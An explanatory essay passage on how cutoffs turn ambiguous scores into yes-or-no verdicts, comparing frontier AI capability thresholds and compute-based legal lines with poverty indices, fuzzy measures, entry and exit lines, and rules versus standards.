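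These results also mainly concern the first ability. None of them tests whether Astra can plan and carry out a whole attack from a general goal, so the results would not have been enough if OpenAI had required both abilities. Under the actual rule, OpenAI did not need to show that Astra can do this.

OpenAI's test results come from a version of Astra with the fuller access that the company gives to people defending computer systems, so they do not show what an ordinary user could do with the default product.

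Two days later OpenAI released the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first model at the Critical level. OpenAI could release it despite this verdict because its rules allow release if the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. Most of the stricter precautions had begun in August, while the verdict was still undetermined, so a later verdict would have made little difference to them.

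### Google's alert thresholds

Google sets two thresholds for each danger. The upper one, a "critical capability level", describes an ability that would call for stronger safeguards. Google sets the lower one, an alert threshold, so that its tests give a warning before a model reaches the critical level. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro and later Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks but not the critical level.

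The lower alert threshold protects against measurement error. Suppose the critical level corresponds to a test score of 80, the alert threshold is 60, and the standard error is 5 points. A model whose true score is exactly 80 would fall below a single threshold at 80 half the time, but below the alert threshold only about once in 30,000 tests.

A model just above or below the alert threshold can still easily get the wrong result. But a mistake there matters less, since the result only determines whether Google looks more closely. Lowering the alert threshold will not reveal a dangerous ability that none of the tests measures.

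### Legal lines and the meaning of "frontier"

Legislators have mostly set thresholds on the amount of computation used to train a model, which is easier to measure than danger. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This number is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it trains on). By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would use 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it just above, although the two versions might be almost equally capable.

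Under the Act, a developer whose model is above this line can still argue that it does not pose a systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the line as posing one. The Act lists seven criteria for such designations: the number of parameters, the training data, the computing power used, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests, the model's reach among businesses, and its number of users. It gives them no weights and no overall cutoff, so designation depends on judgement rather than a count. The only criterion with a number is business reach, where the Act presumes a high impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

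California's 2025 law SB 53 sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Under both laws, the first verdict is quick and predictable because it doesn't require measuring what the model can do. But as training methods improve, models below a fixed threshold become more capable.

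Other definitions compare a model with its rivals. For its 2023 AI Safety Summit, the British government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced current models. GPT-4 met that definition in 2023 but no longer does, although its abilities have not changed. A relative cutoff keeps up with progress without revision, but it does not measure how dangerous models are, so a dangerous model slightly behind the leaders would not count as frontier.

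Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* requires the company to publish a risk analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Suppose "significantly" means 10 per cent better on some scale, the last model analysed scored 100, and each later model scores 4 points more than the one before. No model is 10 per cent better than its predecessor, but the third scores 112 and needs an analysis. Comparing new models with the last one analysed therefore prevents a series of small gains from escaping review. But the policy does not define "significantly", so the company still has to decide how large the total gain must be.

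## Alternatives to a single yes-or-no verdict

Anthropic dropped its all-or-nothing thresholds partly because test results had become too ambiguous for a yes-or-no verdict. People who measure poverty have faced the same problem for longer and have several ways to avoid a single verdict or make it less abrupt. Each removes some of the choices that can flip a verdict but usually adds new ones.

### Reporting every indicator

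A dashboard reports each indicator separately instead of combining them. It still needs a list of indicators and often pass marks for them, but it has no weights or overall cutoff, so it gives no overall verdict that could change.

Ravallion (2010), in *Guest Blog*, argued for this approach when the global MPI first appeared. Ravallion, then director of the World Bank's research department, compared the index to adding apples and oranges without knowing their prices. Economists can use market prices as weights when they measure a household's consumption, but schooling and a child's life have no market price. In the MPI, a child's death counts as much as a dirt floor, cooking with wood and a lack of basic possessions combined. Ravallion thought many people would reject that trade-off if they noticed it, and wanted each country to debate such choices openly.

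He also objected that the MPI needs every indicator for the same household, so all the data must come from one survey, even when other surveys measure some of the indicators better. In *Mashup Indices of Development*, Ravallion (2011) extended the criticism to any index whose designers can choose the indicators and weights with little theory to guide them.

Defenders of the Alkire-Foster method reply that a dashboard hides who suffers several deprivations at once. Alkire and colleagues imagine two villages, each with four people and four indicators. In the first, each person has a different deprivation, and in the second, one person has all four. A dashboard shows a deprivation rate of 25 per cent on every indicator in both villages. With a cutoff of two deprivations, only the person with all four counts as poor.

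Alkire and Robles (2016), in *Measuring Multidimensional Poverty*, built a dashboard from the MPI's ten indicators for 5.2 billion people. The most common deprivation was a lack of clean cooking fuel, at 53 per cent, followed by inadequate sanitation, at 40 per cent. The dashboard alone showed only that between 53 and 100 per cent of people had at least one deprivation. The actual figure, calculated from the household data, was 75 per cent. Alkire and Robles recommend that dashboards also report how many deprivations people have at the same time. This requires no weights, but it does require data on every indicator for the same households, and therefore the single survey that Ravallion dislikes.

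This reply fails when there is only one case, because a list of one AI model's test results shows exactly which tests it passed together. But readers who need a decision must combine the results themselves, with weights that nobody else can see.

Governments are having the same argument about measures of national progress. In May 2026 the UN's High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP (2026) proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators, including a multidimensional poverty index to capture overlapping deprivations. The group acknowledged that when one indicator improves and another worsens, a dashboard can't show clearly whether a country is better off overall. It also recommended developing a few headline figures, but its members could not agree on any. According to the UN (2026), opinion was still divided after a consultation that ended in August, with some favoring no headline number, some a few,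 and others a single index.

The choice of formula may matter less than this disagreement suggests. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 methods on ten fictitious countries and found that most gave similar rankings. Rankings differed mainly for countries with very uneven results and under methods that derive the weights from the data. A headline figure is therefore most misleading for cases with uneven results, where readers most need the separate indicators.

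### Keeping the cutoff but adding degrees

A second approach keeps the cutoff but also takes account of how far each case is above it. The MPI value is an example. Alkire and Foster call it the adjusted headcount ratio:

*M*₀ = *H* × *A* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *c*ᵢρₖ

*H* is the share of people who are poor, *A* is their average score and *n* is the number of people. Each poor person adds their score *c*ᵢ to the sum, and everyone else adds zero.

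Suppose five people have 6, 5, 4, 3 and 1 of six equally weighted deprivations.

| Cutoff | People who are poor | Share poor (*H*) | Average score (*A*) | Adjusted headcount ratio (*M*₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 3 of 6 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 of 6 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 5 of 6 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| 6 of 6 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Each step removes one person, so the share always falls by 0.20. The adjusted ratio falls by 0.03 at the first step, when the person with one deprivation drops out, and by 0.17 at the last. It also falls by a smaller percentage than the share does, because the people who drop out have the lowest scores among the poor. In the original MPI, a cutoff slightly above one third would have lowered the share of poor people by an average of 17.6 per cent. If the average score of the poor were one half, the adjusted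 ratio would fall by 11.7 per cent.

This makes the total more stable but does nothing for the individual, whose contribution still jumps at the cutoff.

Alkire and Foster also propose measures that count how deep each deprivation is. In the simplest, a person whose income is 1 per cent below the line adds 0.01 for that deprivation instead of 1. This smooths the effect of crossing the pass mark for each indicator, but not the effect of crossing the overall cutoff. For example, if the cutoff is four deprivations out of six, a person with three deprivations, each with a shortfall of one half, is not counted as poor and contributes 0. If their income then slips to 1 per cent below the line, they become poor and their contribution jumps to 0.25, because the three older shortfalls now count too.

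For indicators recorded only as ordered categories, Tavares (2026), in *Measuring the depth of multidimensional poverty with ordinal data*, proposes measuring the depth of a person's deprivation as the share of the population better off than that person on the indicator, divided by the share better off than the worst-off person. Suppose 10 per cent of people have no toilet, 20 per cent have a pit latrine, 20 per cent share a toilet and 50 per cent have their own, which is the minimum standard. The depths are 1 for no toilet, 70/90 or 0.78 for a latrine, and 50/90 or 0.56 for a shared toilet.

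In administrative data from Brazil, Tavares found people whose deprivations were few but deep, and a count would give them low priority. But the depth measure still jumps at the pass mark, from 0 to 0.56 in the example. It can also change when a person's own situation doesn't. If half of the people without a toilet got a latrine, the depth for those who share a toilet would fall to 0.53. To prevent this, Tavares proposes comparing people with a fixed population, such as that of a base year, though someone has to choose the year.

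### Replacing the line with a slope

If a billionaire loses one dollar at a time, no single dollar makes them poor, yet eventually they are. Alkire and colleagues use this old puzzle to explain the appeal of fuzzy sets, to which a case can belong partly. For a test of ability, the evaluator replaces the pass mark with a lower line *a* and an upper line *b*. A score *x* below *a* counts as 0, a score above *b* counts as 1, and a score in between counts as

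*m*(*x*) = (*x* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*)

If credit rises in a straight line from 0 at 40 per cent to 1 at 60 per cent, System A's results of 72, 66, 58, 51, 44 and 20 per cent become 1, 1, 0.9, 0.55, 0.2 and 0, for an overall score of 0.61. If a retest lowered the 51 to 49, the overall score would fall only to 0.59. With a pass mark of 50 per cent, the same change would lower it from 0.67 to 0.50.

The evaluator now has to justify two cutoffs instead of one, and the shape of the slope between them. A slope from 30 to 70 gives System A 0.58, and one from 45 to 65 gives 0.49. Anyone acting on the result also needs a level at which to act. If that level is 0.6, System A is above it with a slope from 40 to 60 and below it with one from 30 to 70, so the verdict can still change.

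Some fuzzy measures appear to avoid these choices by using people's ranks. Crescenzi and Mori (2023), in *On the estimation of fuzzy poverty indices*, describe one in which a person's degree of poverty is

*m* = (1 − *F*)^α

where *F* is the share of people whose income is no higher than theirs. Researchers choose α so that the average degree of poverty equals the ordinary poverty rate, which itself depends on a line. In a large population that average is 1/(1 + α), so a poverty rate of 20 per cent requires α = 4, and someone with the median income is 0.06 poor. If the government raises its poverty line and the rate becomes 25 per cent, α falls to 3 and the same person becomes 0.13 poor. The old line still affects everyone's result, but less visibly.

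Partial membership also differs from uncertainty. An evaluator can usually turn an "undetermined" test into a pass or a fail by adding enough tasks, but if System A's true success rate is 51 per cent, its membership stays at 0.55 however many the evaluator adds.

### Separate lines for entry and exit

When a system's score is close to the cutoff, the verdict can switch back and forth across repeated tests. One remedy is to set a higher cutoff for entering the "above" class than for leaving it. Suppose a company tests an AI system every month and applies extra safeguards while the verdict is "above". The system's true score is 60, and each measurement has a standard error of 4.

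| Month | Score | One line at 60 | Enter at 65, leave below 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | below | below |
| 2 | 61 | above | below |
| 3 | 59 | below | below |
| 4 | 62 | above | below |
| 5 | 57 | below | below |
| 6 | 66 | above | above |
| 7 | 63 | above | above |
| 8 | 58 | below | above |
| 9 | 61 | above | above |
| 10 | 54 | below | below |

The verdict switches eight times with the single line and twice with the pair of lines. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, it switches on average every two months with one line and about every nine and a half months with two.

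This approach responds more slowly to real changes. If a system's true score rises to 62, it is classed as "above" after an average of 1.4 tests with the single line but 4.4 with the higher entry line, so the public goes without the safeguards for about three more months. If the true score of a system already classed as "above" falls to 58, the developer pays for unnecessary safeguards for the same extra time.

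The company can shift the delay from one party to the other by moving the entry and exit lines. With entry at 60 and exit below 50, the safeguards start as promptly as with a single line. But if the true score then fell to 58, the developer would wait an average of 44 months to remove them. That may be reasonable when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, though a narrower gap would shorten the developer's wait.

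The UN's list of least developed countries has separate cutoffs for joining and leaving. At the 2024 review, the income criterion was 1,088 dollars per person or less to join and 1,306 or more to leave. Countries normally have to meet the conditions for leaving at two successive reviews, three years apart. This delay lets a country keep its trade preferences for longer, at the expense of the governments that grant them. Because the cutoffs differ, two countries with an income of 1,200 dollars per person can have different verdicts depending on their histories, which may seem unfair to the one that is off the list.

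### Several rankings instead of one

Sometimes people disagree about a ranking because they need different things. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) studied about 89,000 votes comparing 52 language models in 116 languages on the website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Grok-4 ranked in the top five overall but last among users writing in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew.

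Moondra and colleagues fitted separate rankings to groups of votes that shared a language, a language family, a type of task or a combination of these. They then looked for a small set of these rankings to replace the single overall ranking. A ranking covers a vote if it assigns the winning model at least a chosen probability of winning. Their simplest method picks the ranking that covers the most votes, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most remaining votes. Five rankings covered over 96 per cent of the votes, compared with 21 per cent for the overall ranking at the same setting.

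That comparison favors the set of five, because a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings predicts it. Together, a ranking and its exact reverse, both with large gaps between models, would cover every vote even if people had voted at random. Moondra and colleagues also measured coverage on the votes they had used to fit the rankings, and some groups had little data. For example, their ranking for creative writing in Italian orders two pairs of models, although no vote compares a model from one pair with a model from the other.

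Language seems to matter, since rankings for a single language separated the models much more clearly than rankings for random groups of votes. A user can benefit by choosing the ranking for their own language and task before looking at the results. Choosing one language is less useful for evaluating dangerous capabilities. An attacker can use whichever language works best, so an evaluator has to look at the model's highest result in any language.

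### The case for a firm line

All these methods give decision-makers more information, but also more freedom to decide what it means. Lawyers have long debated how much freedom to allow. In 1992 the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, from standards, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed. Lawmakers settle what a rule requires before anyone acts, but leave courts to settle what a standard requires afterwards. Rules take more work to write but less to follow and enforce, so they are worth writing when the same situation comes up often.

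From 1995, Montana's daytime speed law for cars set a standard instead of a number, requiring only a "reasonable and prudent" speed. An officer who stopped a driver at 85 miles an hour gave no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. In 1998 the state's supreme court struck the law down as too vague, and the legislature replaced it with a numerical limit. A limit of 75 is hardly safer than one of 76, but drivers and courts can tell whether someone has broken a numerical limit.

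Kaplow's argument about cost supports fixed thresholds for poverty programmes, which judge millions of similar households. It is weaker for frontier AI models, because developers release few of them and each raises new problems. The better argument for fixed thresholds on AI models is that a company can commit to one before it knows which verdict would suit it. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

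Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued in 2024 that limits on risk are better in principle than limits on capability but much harder to check reliably. They recommended using the acceptable level of risk to set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds for decisions.

Committing to a rule before seeing the results is more valuable when verdicts are unstable. System B was above the cutoff under most, but not all, of the 63 defensible rules, so someone who chose the rule afterward could get either verdict and defend it. If the evaluator had published one rule beforehand, outsiders could check the verdict against it, even if they would have preferred another rule.

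A commitment to a numerical cutoff works only if it also covers the list of tests, the software that runs the model, whether the average or the best attempt counts, and what happens when a result is undetermined. It also needs a rule about amendments, such as applying new wording only to models the company has not yet begun to test. Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons two weeks before releasing Mythos 5, and such a rule might have required it to judge the model by the older wording.

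A fixed threshold can also commit a company to a mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 far exceeded the threshold for speeding up code, yet METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. A pledge to pause at that threshold would have stopped a model that probably wasn't dangerous in this respect. A company that revises its rule on a schedule can replace outdated tests without being free to change the rule whenever a result is inconvenient.

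Whether a cutoff is needed depends on what people will do with the verdict. A benefits office must either pay a family or not, and has to treat similar families alike. A company must either release a model or not, and stands to gain from one of the answers. Lawmakers who protect animals must specify which ones. All three need a cutoff, even if its exact position is partly arbitrary.

Policymakers who need a cutoff can still limit how much changes when someone crosses it. Income tax has firm lines between its bands, but a person who earns one pound over a line pays the higher rate only on that pound. A benefit that shrinks gradually as income rises also avoids a sudden loss, and it gives families less reason to hide small changes in income.

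A cutoff is unnecessary when nobody has to make a yes-or-no decision. A doctor can match treatment to the severity of a patient's depression, although an insurer that pays only for diagnosed illness needs a verdict. A researcher tracking poverty can publish the whole distribution of scores. An evaluator describing System A could report that it passed four of six tests, that the cutoff was four, and that it passed one of the four by one percentage point.

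The same measure may need a verdict for some uses and not for others. For most purposes, GPT-5's scores in ten domains are more informative than a verdict on whether it is an AGI. But when money depends on the verdict, someone has to decide what counts as AGI. Under an agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, some of the terms depended on an independent panel confirming that OpenAI had reached AGI.
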